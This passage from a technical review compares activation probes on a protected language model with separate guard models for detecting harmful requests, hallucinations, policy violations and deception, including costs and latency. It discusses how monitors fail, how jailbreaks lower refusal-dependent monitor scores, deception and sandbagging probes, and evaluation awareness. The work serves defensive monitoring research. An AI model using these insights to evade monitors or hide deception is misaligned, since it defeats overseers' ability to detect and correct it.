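The study doesn't include live traffic, and its test texts were built the same way as its training texts. A change of data can matter more than model size. Fomin's probes lost 8 to 16.5 points of AUROC on unfamiliar datasets, while the difference between the 7B and 72B models on the truth task is only about 4 points.

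The study also leaves out text written by the model being read, where the property of interest may be a state of that model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the larger a model is, the more clearly probes detect whether it distinguishes a test from ordinary use, with AUROC following a power law in size across four model families. A small reader might fail to recognize a test that the large model recognizes, and even if the small reader did recognize it, that would not prove that the large model had.

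When a probe predicts a model's own mistakes, larger models do not always give better results. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the AUROC of such probes was 0.726 on Pythia-1.4B, 0.660 on Pythia-6.9B and 0.671 on Qwen2.5-7B. This doesn't contradict the size law, because each probe had to detect a different set of mistakes. Pythia-1.4B answered 33% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 64%, and a more accurate model's remaining mistakes may be harder to detect.

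### Why some experiments find almost no effect of size

These results seem to conflict with those of Singh and colleagues, whose seven readers, ranging from 0.5B to 9B, all scored about the same on RAGTruth. The size law rules out the narrowness of that range as the main cause, because the truth curve predicts a 45% fall in error between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies used.

The table compares this with the change Singh and colleagues measured between the same two models on different datasets. All rows use their general detector, not the one they trained only on RAGTruth.

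| Dataset | Error, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Error, Qwen2.5-7B | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedHallu | 0.026 | 0.010 | 62% |
| ANLI | 0.114 | 0.062 | 46% |
| MiniCheck-Synthetic | 0.216 | 0.162 | 25% |
| LLM-AggreFact | 0.257 | 0.244 | 5% |
| RAGTruth | 0.197 | 0.189 | 4% |

On ANLI, the error fell almost exactly as much as the truth curve predicts. In the other families, the error on ANLI fell by 31% between the two Gemma models and by 16% between the two LLaMA models, while an α of 0.22 predicts falls of 28% and 19%. The match is this close partly by luck, since α varies between families and tasks. But the two studies mostly agree outside RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact.

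On easy data, larger readers do no better because small ones already score near the maximum. On HaluEval, which is not in the table, all seven readers had an AUROC of at least 0.997. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar result for four Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B. Each model answered factual questions under a system prompt that told it either to be honest or to lie, and the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size.

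That task was probably easier than detecting a lie. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. In the two models where Kumar checked, the probe detected these examples just as well as real lies, so it may have detected only the instruction to lie, which even a 1B model can represent. Kumar also cites earlier work by Boxo and colleagues, in which deception probes were near chance on a 1.5B model and reached 0.8 to 0.9 accuracy on 7B to 14B models.

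RAGTruth is not saturated in this sense, since the readers' scores are far from perfect. The detector also used the three features that do not depend on the reader on ANLI, where the reader's size clearly mattered. Those features could therefore explain the flat result on RAGTruth only if they are more informative there than on ANLI.

Differences between RAGTruth's tasks could have the same effect. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), hallucinations are much more common in RAGTruth's data descriptions than in its other tasks. A detector can therefore gain some AUROC by recognizing a data description, which should be easy with a model of any size.

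Wrong labels also make good and poor readers look more alike. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) found 1,546 RAGTruth cases where refined annotations differed from the originals. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked no hallucination.

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of a has a measured AUROC of 0.8a + 0.1, so even a perfect detector would score 0.90. Improving a from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the true error, but the measured AUROC rises only from 0.82 to 0.86, and the measured error falls by 22%.

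Random errors at that rate would not fully explain the RAGTruth result, because correcting the readers' scores for them would increase the fall from 4% to only about 8%. Several causes may contribute. Separating them would require rerunning the readers without the shared features, scoring each RAGTruth task separately, and using the refined labels.

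## What guards respond to, and what a second model cannot see

A larger reader or cleaner labels can improve a reading guard only if the text contains evidence of what the guard should detect. The text of a harmful request contains evidence that the request is harmful, but it may not show whether the protected model is about to comply, because two models can respond differently to the same request.

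### Properties of the text and states of the writer

The table lists some things an operator might want to detect and what each one depends on.

| What the guard should detect | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A request for a weapon recipe | The request |
| An answer that contradicts its source | The answer and the source |
| An invented date | The answer and the true date |
| A request from someone without authorization | The request and facts about the user |
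| A model that is about to comply | The request and the model |
| A lie | The answer and what the model believes |

A model's belief here means the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt favours a false one.

A reading guard computes its score from the text, so identical texts get identical scores. Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1932, when it opened in 1934. The model may have learned the wrong year in training, or it may have learned the right one and be following a hidden instruction to lie. If the sentence is the same in both cases, no reading guard, however large, can tell the lie from the mistake, and its AUROC on a collection of such sentences is 0.5.

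However, a lie often changes the text in other ways. If half of the lies contained something that honest mistakes never contain, such as needless insistence, a reader could rank those lies above every mistake, and its AUROC would rise to 0.75. A reader can also process the prompt, and if the prompt contains the instruction to lie, the reader only has to detect that instruction, which may be all that Kumar's deception probes did.

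The writer's activations are also computed from text, and running the writer on the same tokens again reproduces them, apart from small numerical differences. A probe on these activations therefore has two possible advantages over a reader. First, the writer may have processed parts of the prompt or its own reasoning that the reader does not receive. An operator can remove this advantage by giving the reader the full context. Second, the activations depend on the writer's weights, which encode what it learned and determine how it will respond. A reader with different weights can only estimate their effect from the text.

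Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues that monitoring advanced models requires more than their outputs, because the models may learn to write innocuous-sounding text. But it also reports that an earlier deception probe had an AUROC of only 0.374 on known facts from MASK, a test for lying, so access to activations does not guarantee detection. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes direct comparisons between probes and text-only monitors as mixed. Probes did at least as well as text-only monitors at predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its answer would be safe, but methods that use a model's internals did not help an agent that audits models. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the writing model's own activations help slightly in detecting factual errors.

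### Detectors of broken rules

Some guards detect whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, audited such detectors on cases from 20 areas, including data protection, healthcare, finance and the policies of online platforms. Each case has a rule and a scenario. The researchers removed the outcome, such as a fine, from the original data because it reveals the verdict.

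Their own detector, the Internal Compliance Score (ICS), is a linear probe that needs no training procedure. A developer runs ten pairs of compliant and violating cases through a model, takes the activation at the last token of each, and computes:

d = (mean of compliant activations − mean of violating activations), scaled to length 1

score = h·d

A high score means that a case looks compliant. The developer needs further labelled cases to choose the layer and the threshold.

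Sadhu and colleagues refitted ICS on nine models, three widely used chat models and six fine-tuned versions of them. Its AUROC ranged from 0.948 to 0.962. They compared it with guards that stay the same whichever model they protect, whose AUROC ranged from 0.697 for SIREN to 0.943 for Latent Policy Guard.

The next table shows that the detectors also differ in training, so this is not clear evidence that using the protected model's activations helps. The table's first three rows use activations from the same model, Llama-3.2-1B.

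| Detector | Trained or calibrated for | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ICS on Llama-3.2-1B | Compliance | 0.952 |
| Small neural network on the same model | Compliance | 0.966 |
| SIREN on the same model | General safety | 0.697 |
| Latent Policy Guard, 4B | Applying a supplied policy | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted for a verdict | No specific training | 0.912 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | General safety | 0.908 |
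| Word classifier | Compliance | 0.896 |
| WildGuard, 7B | General safety | 0.875 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | General safety | 0.749 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | General safety | 0.643 |

SIREN and the small neural network have the same access, so the 0.269 difference in their AUROCs must come from how their developers built and trained them. Most of it probably comes from the training data. The choice of examples also mattered for GradSafe, a detector based on gradients. With the same design, it scored 0.564 using its original safety examples and 0.908 using sixteen pairs of compliance cases as a reference. Even a classifier that uses only words beat most of the safety guards once it had compliance labels.

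The protected models wrote none of the texts, as in Wu and Wei's experiments, so the audit also tests ICS as a reading guard. An operator could run ICS on Llama-3.2-1B alone and get an AUROC of 0.952 whichever model it protects, about the same as refitting ICS on each model. The reader's size hardly matters here, since ICS scored 0.955 on a 70B Llama and 0.964 on a 72B Qwen.

These scores look less impressive next to simple baselines. Because the procedure picks the best layer, even random directions reached an average of 0.714. A direction fitted to separate positive from negative film reviews reached 0.914. Before the experiment, Sadhu and colleagues set a target of beating the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 areas, but ICS did so in 11.

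To find out what ICS responds to, they changed the rule and refitted the detector each time.

| Input | AUROC of ICS |
|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 |
| Scenario without a rule | 0.955 |
| Rule from another area and scenario | 0.955 |
| Rule without a scenario | 0.563 |

ICS performs equally well without the rule, so it detects scenarios that sound like violations. The paper calls this rule blindness. This is possible because the scenario alone is usually enough to predict the label in the test cases.

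Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote 200 sets of cases in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label. In one set, a rule lets a bank use simplified checks on dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and institutional accounts below $5,000, and a second rule swaps the two limits. In one scenario the bank uses simplified checks on a personal account with $2,500, and in the other on an institutional account with the same amount. The first scenario violates only the first rule, and the second violates only the second rule.

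On these cases, the original ICS scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on three models. The general safety guards also scored at chance, as expected, because they are not designed to apply a supplied rule. Latent Policy Guard receives the rule but scored only 0.535. When the researchers replaced a violated rule with its permissive counterpart, it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, even though it cited the right clause more than 90% of the time.

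The text contains all the information needed for a correct verdict, so access to another model's activations would not solve the problem. More computation seems to help. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.507 when it had to answer at once and 0.849 when it could reason step by step, although the second figure comes from a sample of 160 cases. Reader size may matter too. Probes trained on the new cases scored at most 0.507 on the 1B model, 0.616 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.670 on Qwen3-8B.

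Even small models did better on Wu and Wei's policy task, with far more labels. But only the rule changes within each pair of examples in that task, so a probe may get some answers right by recognizing whether the rule is strict or permissive. Sadhu and colleagues built an earlier test with the same weakness, and probes trained on it reached 0.874 and 0.887 on the 1B model. It is unclear how much Wu and Wei's result depends on this shortcut.

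### Judging a request or predicting a refusal

A probe on the protected model's activations may detect either that a request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse it. The two are hard to tell apart because models refuse most requests that are plainly harmful. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, separated them by comparing 15 chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They tested 38 monitors, using activations from either the last token of the request or the last token before the reply.

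Their main statistic uses the prompts on which two models, A and B, disagree, so that one refuses and the other answers. Let π(A) be the AUROC of A's monitor for predicting A's refusals on these prompts, and π(B) the same for B. Then:

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If the two monitors always agree on a prompt's score, Π is zero, because a score that favours A's refusals counts against B's. For example, if π(A) is 0.7, π(B) is 0.3. Π is positive only if each monitor's score depends on its own model, so a reading guard that gives each prompt one score, whichever model it protects, always has a Π of zero.

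The researchers applied this to Latent Guard, an existing monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. On ordinary prompts, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, the model's own probability of starting with a refusal had a Π of 0.45. The activations at the end of the request therefore mostly reflect the request, while those just before the reply also reflect what the model is about to do.

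Mishra and colleagues measured detection on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded to make them harder to classify. Some harmful prompts used slang or misspellings, some gave a persuasive justification, and others were jailbreaks. The models refused a median of 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set thresholds so that every monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

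| Detector | Uses | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | Activations | 24.1% |
| Linear probe, end of request | Activations | 31.5% |
| Small neural network, end of request | Activations | 36.0% |
| Word classifier | Text | 23.9% |
| Logistic regression on sentence vectors | Text | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on sentence vectors | Text | 34.9% |
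| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Text | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | Activations | 43.9% |

The last version of Latent Guard used 100 examples per class. Llama Guard 3 was not trained on the study's examples, and the other detectors used 2,000 per class. All figures are medians over the 15 models.

At the end of the request, the activations of models with up to 32 billion parameters were about as useful as the output of a small sentence encoder, which supports using a small reader to judge requests. The larger models were clearly better only on persuasively framed requests, where a linear probe trained with 2,000 examples per class had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the same kind of classifier on sentence vectors.

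Applied just before the reply, Latent Guard caught more harmful prompts than the model itself refused in 12 of the 15 models, with a median gain of 7.4 points. Monitors that depended more on the model's own decision tended to gain more. On the reworded prompts, every monitor with a Π of at least 0.25 had a median gain of 4 to 10 points, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3. A monitor that depends on the model's decision is a poor safeguard against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that makes the model more likely to comply also lowers the monitor's score.

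Part of the gain also comes from the study counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. The researchers checked the replies to 135 harmful prompts that this method counted as answered, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitized answers or refusals in different words.

An operator whose model already refuses some harmful requests needs a guard mainly to catch the ones it answers. Of the harmful prompts counted as answered, monitors that read the protected model's activations just before its reply caught between 15% and 20%. Llama Guard 3, a separate model without access to those activations, caught 19%, which is as good as the best monitors. Both kinds of guard did poorly on these prompts, and they often missed the same persuasively framed requests.

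How activation monitors compare with refusal also depends on the kind of prompt. The models refused only 4.7% of harmful requests with a persuasive justification, and most monitors caught more than that, up to 26% at the end of the request. The models refused 64.8% of requests reworded with slang or misspellings, and most monitors at the end of the request caught fewer. A guard that is no better than refusal overall can therefore still add protection against the kinds of request that models refuse least often.

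The study gives some idea of how well text alone can predict whether a model will refuse. On harmful prompts, a word classifier had an AUROC of 0.62 for separating those the model refused from those it answered, while Latent Guard reached 0.90 just before the reply. The classifier's scores were not specific to any one model's refusals, so a reader trained to predict a particular model's decisions might do better. Its scores would differ between models, so it could have a positive Π. Mishra and colleagues did not test such a reader.

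### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A guard can also fail on evidence that is in the text. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, asked whether probes can tell a harmful request from legitimate work on the same subject, such as spreading malware from analyzing it after an attack. He treats the correct label H as a function of three things:

H = h(T, I, C)

T is the text, I is the user's intent and C is the context, which includes the user's role and authorization. A model receives I and C only as far as the text expresses them.

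For each of five models, Schwarz fitted a probe to 100 harmful and 100 ordinary harmless requests. He set its threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. He then tested the probe, unchanged, on 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic with similar framing. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them.

| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful caught, matched | Harmless blocked, matched |
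|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

At the same thresholds, the probes blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a common test for excessive refusal. An operator who relied on that test would not have noticed the problem.

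The harmful request scored higher than its harmless match in 83% to 93% of pairs, but this is not enough for a usable threshold. If the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 for malware, and 6 and 5 for fraud, the probe ranks both pairs correctly. But a threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked) was between 22.9% and 32.9%.

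Entanglement Wall refers to this combination of excellent results on broad data, much worse ranking on matched pairs, and errors that remain after a threshold change. Three of the five probes met all the criteria Schwarz set for it in advance, while the evidence on the two Qwen probes was mixed. Other classifiers trained on the same activations made the opposite error. They caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful requests, though they blocked at most 21.4% of the harmless ones.

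The activations do contain the distinction. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on matched pairs from the three smaller models reached an AUROC between 0.980 and 0.995 on pairs outside their training data. A word-based classifier reached 0.955 with the same kind of training, but 0.535 when trained on the broad data. A small reader could probably learn much of this distinction too, if its developer had suitable examples. The word-based classifier's high score also suggests that the wording of the pairs still contains some clues, so real requests may be harder to classify.

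The two largest models lost the least AUROC, but the models also differed in family and training, and two of the smaller ones had altered refusal behaviour. Schwarz therefore draws no conclusion about size.

No probe can establish whether a user has permission to test a company's network if the only evidence is the user's claim. Neither the protected model nor the smaller one has that information. Schwarz suggests that safety systems check the user's role and authorization directly, and that a high or low probe score should not override what they find.

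### Deception in text from a 70B model

Deception is harder for a reader to detect, because the label depends on what the writer believes or intends. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Sadhu and colleagues note that Apollo published these figures without comparing the probes with a word classifier or random directions.

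In a later test, a researcher used five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters as reading guards for the 70B model's responses, and trained a probe on each. The responses came from three datasets. In the first, the model plays a role that may involve lying. In the second, it makes insider trades and may conceal them. The third covers sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

When training and test examples came from the same dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. In the role-playing data, AUROC rose with reader size within the Llama family, from 0.863 at 1B to 0.908 at 3B and 0.936 at 8B. So the text contains patterns that correlate with deception, and larger readers detect them better.

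Those patterns did not carry over to other datasets. The researcher tested each probe on the two datasets it had not been trained on, which gave 30 results with an average AUROC of 0.468. Probes trained on role-playing did worst on sandbagging, where they scored between 0.157 and 0.273. They consistently ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Reversing the scores would raise these AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but an operator would need labelled examples from the new data to know to do this.

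Differences in format may explain part of this, since the role-playing data consists of free dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. Every model, including the 1B one, had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 on the sandbagging data, which suggests that the probes relied on some shortcut instead of detecting the writer's state.

The test's author warns that these results neither refute Apollo Research's findings on the 70B model nor show that all deception probes fail. The test did not measure how well probes on the 70B model transfer between the three datasets. The small models also wrote none of the responses, so the test cannot show how well a probe detects a small model's own deception.

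### Testing what the writer's activations add

The poor transfer could come from the small readers, the datasets or the probes. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to train probes on the 70B model and on a small reader, using the same responses and labels for both, then test both on every dataset. The reader should receive the same prompt as the 70B model, since otherwise the comparison would also measure the effect of instructions missing from the reader's prompt.

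If the 70B model's probes did better, the reason could still be only that a larger model interprets the text better. Probing a model of similar size from another family as it reads the same text would help to check this. If its probes matched the 70B model's own, the advantage would come from capability rather than from access to the internal state of the model that wrote the text.

A stricter test would use identical sentences that are lies in some cases and honest mistakes in others. For example, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model to give false answers about facts it has learned, and train another copy on the false facts. If both copies gave the same answers to the same prompts, no reader of the text could tell the lies from the mistakes better than chance. A probe that separated the two copies on facts outside the probe's training data would be using information from the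 model that wrote the text, which the text itself does not contain. The researcher would still have to rule out that the probe was merely recognizing which copy it was applied to.

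## The computing cost of monitoring with a forward pass

When the evidence is in the text, as it usually is for harmful requests, a smaller model can often detect it. Whether that model is worth running depends partly on how much computation it adds. It has to run its own forward pass on every request, while a probe on the protected model uses activations that the protected model computes anyway.

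### Why reading costs less than writing

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) explains that a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel in one forward pass, but has to generate its reply one token at a time, with a pass for each. Engineers call the first step prefill and the second decoding.

Prefill and decoding take about the same arithmetic per token, but decoding uses the hardware less efficiently. The processor has to fetch each weight from memory before using it, and the weights of a 70B model take up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. In prefill, the processor uses each fetched weight for all the tokens in the prompt, but in decoding it has to fetch the weights again for every new token, so it spends most of its time moving data.

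Serving systems therefore write replies to many users at once, so that each weight they fetch is used for every reply. The processor must also fetch stored attention data, which differs for every conversation, so sharing weights reduces only part of the fetching. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives an example of an H20 chip writing 64 replies at once. The chip can do 74 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but decoding needs only about 11 operations per byte. Even if the chip fetches data at 80% of its maximum speed, it uses only 80% × 11/74, or 12%, of its computing capacity.

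*SARATHI* (2023) found that writing a token with a 13B LLaMA model on an A6000 chip took 200 times as long as reading one with a single request, and 16.7 times as long per token with 18 requests at once. The ratio depends on the model and the hardware, but a guard that only reads avoids the slower step. Its advantage shrinks on very short texts, because the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for only a few tokens. According to *SPAD* (2025), memory speed starts to limit prefill, the reading step, when the text is as short as about 64 tokens.

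### The price of a guard for a 70B model

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A 70B model that receives 2,000 tokens and writes 500 therefore needs about 2 × 70 billion × 2,500 = 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations. The table compares this with guards that check the whole conversation once.

| Guard | Operations | Share of the protected model's arithmetic |
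|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the 70B model, every token | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 0.00001% |
| 1B reader | 5 × 10¹² | 1.4% |
| 8B reader | 4 × 10¹³ | 11.4% |
| 8B text guard that also writes 200 tokens | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 12.3% |

The reader's probe adds almost no computation, so the reader's computation as a fraction of the protected model's is its size divided by the protected model's size. For a mixture-of-experts model, size here means the number of parameters used per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, so an 8B reader would need more than twice as much computation as the model it guards.

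The rule leaves out the part of attention whose arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. According to McKenzie and colleagues' formulas, this part adds 2% to the 70B model's arithmetic at 2,500 tokens but almost doubles it at 100,000. It adds proportionally more to small models' arithmetic, so at 100,000 tokens the 1B reader's share rises to 3.2% and the 8B reader's to 16%.

A reader also needs more computation if it has to stop a harmful reply midway. If it rereads everything from the first token after every 50 tokens of the reply, its ten passes cover 22,750 tokens in total. The 8B reader would then need slightly more arithmetic than the 70B model itself, and the 1B reader would need 13% as much as the 70B model. Keeping the reader's attention data between checks avoids the rereading, but each check then processes only 50 new tokens, so few that memory speed becomes the limit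 instead of arithmetic.

### Guards that write out their reasoning

Some text guards write an explanation before they give a verdict. In the example above, 200 tokens of reasoning raise an 8B guard's share of the arithmetic by less than one percentage point, but they increase the delay much more. If the single-request ratio from *SARATHI* held for this guard, writing 200 tokens would take as long as reading 40,000, or sixteen times as long as reading the conversation.

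Handling 18 requests at once would cut the machine time per request to about what it takes to read 3,300 tokens. At 10 milliseconds per step, a user would still wait two seconds for the verdict, because the guard needs 200 steps to finish each explanation. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that reasoning tasks spend a larger share of their time in decoding.

A text guard can avoid this delay by outputting a one-word answer, as the classifiers of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues do. It then uses about as much computation as a reading guard of the same size, so an operator can choose between the two based on accuracy.

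### Where the million-fold saving comes from

McKenzie and colleagues report that their probes use about a millionth of the computation of text guards with similar accuracy. An 8B guard takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, while their attention probe takes 2 × 8,192 = 16,384.

This calculation leaves out the computation that produces the 70B model's activations, which is reasonable when that model is already answering the user. It does not apply to a reading guard, which has no existing forward pass to reuse. A probe on a separate 8B reader would need the reader's 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token as well as its own few thousand, so it would save almost no computation over an 8B text guard.

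Even monitoring with the protected model's own activations requires another forward pass if the conversation is put into a new format. When McKenzie and colleagues prompted the 70B model for a verdict, they put the conversation into a new template and counted the compute needed to process all of it again. They note that asking the question at the end of the original conversation could take less compute, but don't know how this would affect accuracy.

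### Memory and delay

A second model also takes up memory. At 16-bit precision, the weights of an 8B reader take 16 gigabytes and those of a 1B reader take 2. Both readers need more memory for the text they are processing. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) measured memory and delay for three text guards and three probes, with Llama-3.2-3B as the protected model. The probes read the protected model's own activations. Each probe first summarizes the tokens within each layer and then combines the layers. The simplest takes an average or maximum, the second learns how much weight to give each token and layer, and the third uses attention.

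| Set-up | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 26 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With pooling probe | 30 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With learned-weight probe | 31 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With attention probe | 40 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With ToxicChat-T5, 0.8B | 88 ms | 8.0 GB |
| With WildGuard, 7B | 100 ms | 21.1 GB |
| With Llama Guard 3, 8B | 123 ms | 22.8 GB |

The guards' extra memory is roughly proportional to their parameter counts, but their extra running time is higher than those counts would suggest. ToxicChat-T5 is about a quarter of the size of the protected model, yet it adds more than twice that model's running time. The attention probe has 35 million parameters, about 1% as many as the protected model, and adds 52% to the running time. For small components, fixed overheads and the way the software runs can affect running time more than the number of operations does.

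The test makes a separate guard look slower than it would usually be in practice. The software handled one prompt at a time, the guard had to finish before the protected model started, and the protected model wrote only one token. Two of the three guards were also more than twice the size of the protected model. If the protected model wrote 500 tokens at 20 milliseconds each, the 97 milliseconds that Llama Guard adds would be about 1% of the total. A guard can also run in parallel with the protected model, and then it delays the user only if it takes longer than the protected model takes to write the first part of the reply.

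Probes that used more computation were more accurate. On WildGuardMix, a large set of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the three probes had F1 scores of 0.828, 0.860 and 0.886, compared with 0.889 for WildGuard. When Meyoyan and Del Corro applied the same probes to ToxicChat without retraining, the scores fell to 0.533, 0.648 and 0.729, compared with 0.708 for WildGuard. The simplest probe is only slightly faster than the learned-weight probe and performs much worse on unfamiliar data.

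### Delay in an optimized serving system

On long requests in an optimized system, a probe can add far less delay. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Ant Group, August 2026) describes a probe that monitors harmful requests, unsafe answers and hallucinations at the same time. It applies a small attention block to the activations of three layers. Ant Group timed the probe on its Ling-3.0-flash model, with 8,192 input and 1,024 output tokens per request and between 1 and 32 requests at once.

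Running the probe only while the model wrote its reply raised the time between output tokens by 0.18% to 0.45% across six load levels. When the probe also ran on the prompt, the first token arrived 0.86% to 2.25% later on average. The second range is uncertain because the average increase was smaller than its standard deviation at three of the six levels. The increase in time between tokens was more consistent.

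Despite its low overhead, the probe was about as accurate as the best separate guards. Its average F1 on unsafe answers was 0.873, compared with 0.860 for the best separate guard, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, though part of the difference may come from training data. On harmful requests, the probe scored 0.867 and the best separate guard, also an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 0.871. But the probe's request score is an average of its output over a reply of up to 512 tokens, so unlike a separate guard, it cannot classify a request before the model starts to answer.

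Ant Group also varied the number of layers. Going from one to three raised the AUROC for hallucinations from 0.775 to 0.796, while eight layers gave only 0.799. For unsafe answers, the final layer alone came within 0.003 of the three-layer version. Each extra layer adds data to move and makes the probe larger, so using every layer may not be worthwhile on a large model.

### Anthropic's comparison of probes and separate classifiers

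In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much detection an operator gets for a given cost. An earlier Anthropic system used Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised running costs by about 25%. The researchers looked for ways to reuse the protected model's computation instead.

All detectors were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about bioweapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways and 2,500 successful attacks that people had written against another system. The detectors processed only prompts, which make up most of the tokens in real traffic.

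The protected model was the largest in a family based on Claude 3 Sonnet. For comparison, the researchers trained four smaller models from the family to act as separate classifiers. These used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the protected model. They ranked the detectors by log-space AUROC, which covers false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

| Detector using the protected model | Assumed cost | Detection compared with the separate classifiers |
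|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.1%* | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Linear probe, peak of the moving average | 0.1%* | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Final layer retrained as a classifier | 4.25%* | About equal to the 25% classifier |

The compute figures marked with an asterisk are illustrative, because the true ones depend on confidential details of the model. The 0.1% for a linear probe is high compared with the earlier calculation, which gives a far smaller number for a 70B model. The added question is about 90 words long. If that is 120 tokens, it would add 6% to the processing of a 2,000-token prompt but only 0.6% for a 20,000-token prompt.

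According to Anthropic's summary, a linear probe performs about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model. For a 70B model, that classifier would have 1.4 billion parameters. If the result carried over to other models, an operator with access to the activations would gain nothing from a 1B reader on this task.

Retraining the final layer gives much better detection for a moderate amount of extra computation. The system runs the protected model as usual, then sends the activations that enter the final layer through a second, retrained copy of that layer. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve detection further. On prompts like those in training, the retrained layer had about the same loss as much smaller classifiers. It did better than they did on unfamiliar prompts, which the researchers attribute to the larger model underneath. An operator who compared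 detectors only on familiar data could therefore underestimate the retrained layer.

The comparison leaves open how well a small model could monitor a larger one. Anthropic trained its small models on amounts of data proportional to their size, and the researchers say that more training, or distillation from a larger model, could make them the better choice. But Anthropic also fine-tuned all the weights of the small classifiers for the task, and a linear probe on an unmodified small model might do worse.

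No one attacked any of these detectors directly. The people who wrote the 2,500 attacks were trying to get past a different system, and did not know about the probes or have access to them. The researchers warn that probes could be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because the probes are built into the model the attacker is manipulating. They believe a detector must be tested against attackers who adapt to it before it is deployed.

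### The cost of two stages

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a two-stage monitor as:

total = first stage + f × second stage

Here f is the first stage's false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it passes on. The formula ignores harmful requests because they are a tiny part of normal traffic. In the experiments, the second stage was a classifier as large as the protected model, so it used 100% of that model's compute. With a probe that uses 0.1% as the first stage and f = 5%, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%. With a reader that uses 2% and the same f, the total is 7%. The next table adds a smaller second stage and a lower f.

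| First stage | Second stage | Total at f = 5% | Total at f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.1% | 100% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Reader, 2% | 100% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| Probe, 0.1% | 25% | 1.35% | 0.35% |
| Reader, 2% | 25% | 3.25% | 2.25% |

When the second stage uses a lot of compute, it accounts for most of the total, so a more accurate first stage can save as much compute as it adds. A reader that uses 2% would match the probe's total of 5.1% if it caught as many harmful requests while passing on only 3.1% of the harmless ones. With a second stage that uses 25%, the reader's total would always be higher than the probe's, because the reader's own 2% exceeds the probe's total of 1.35%.

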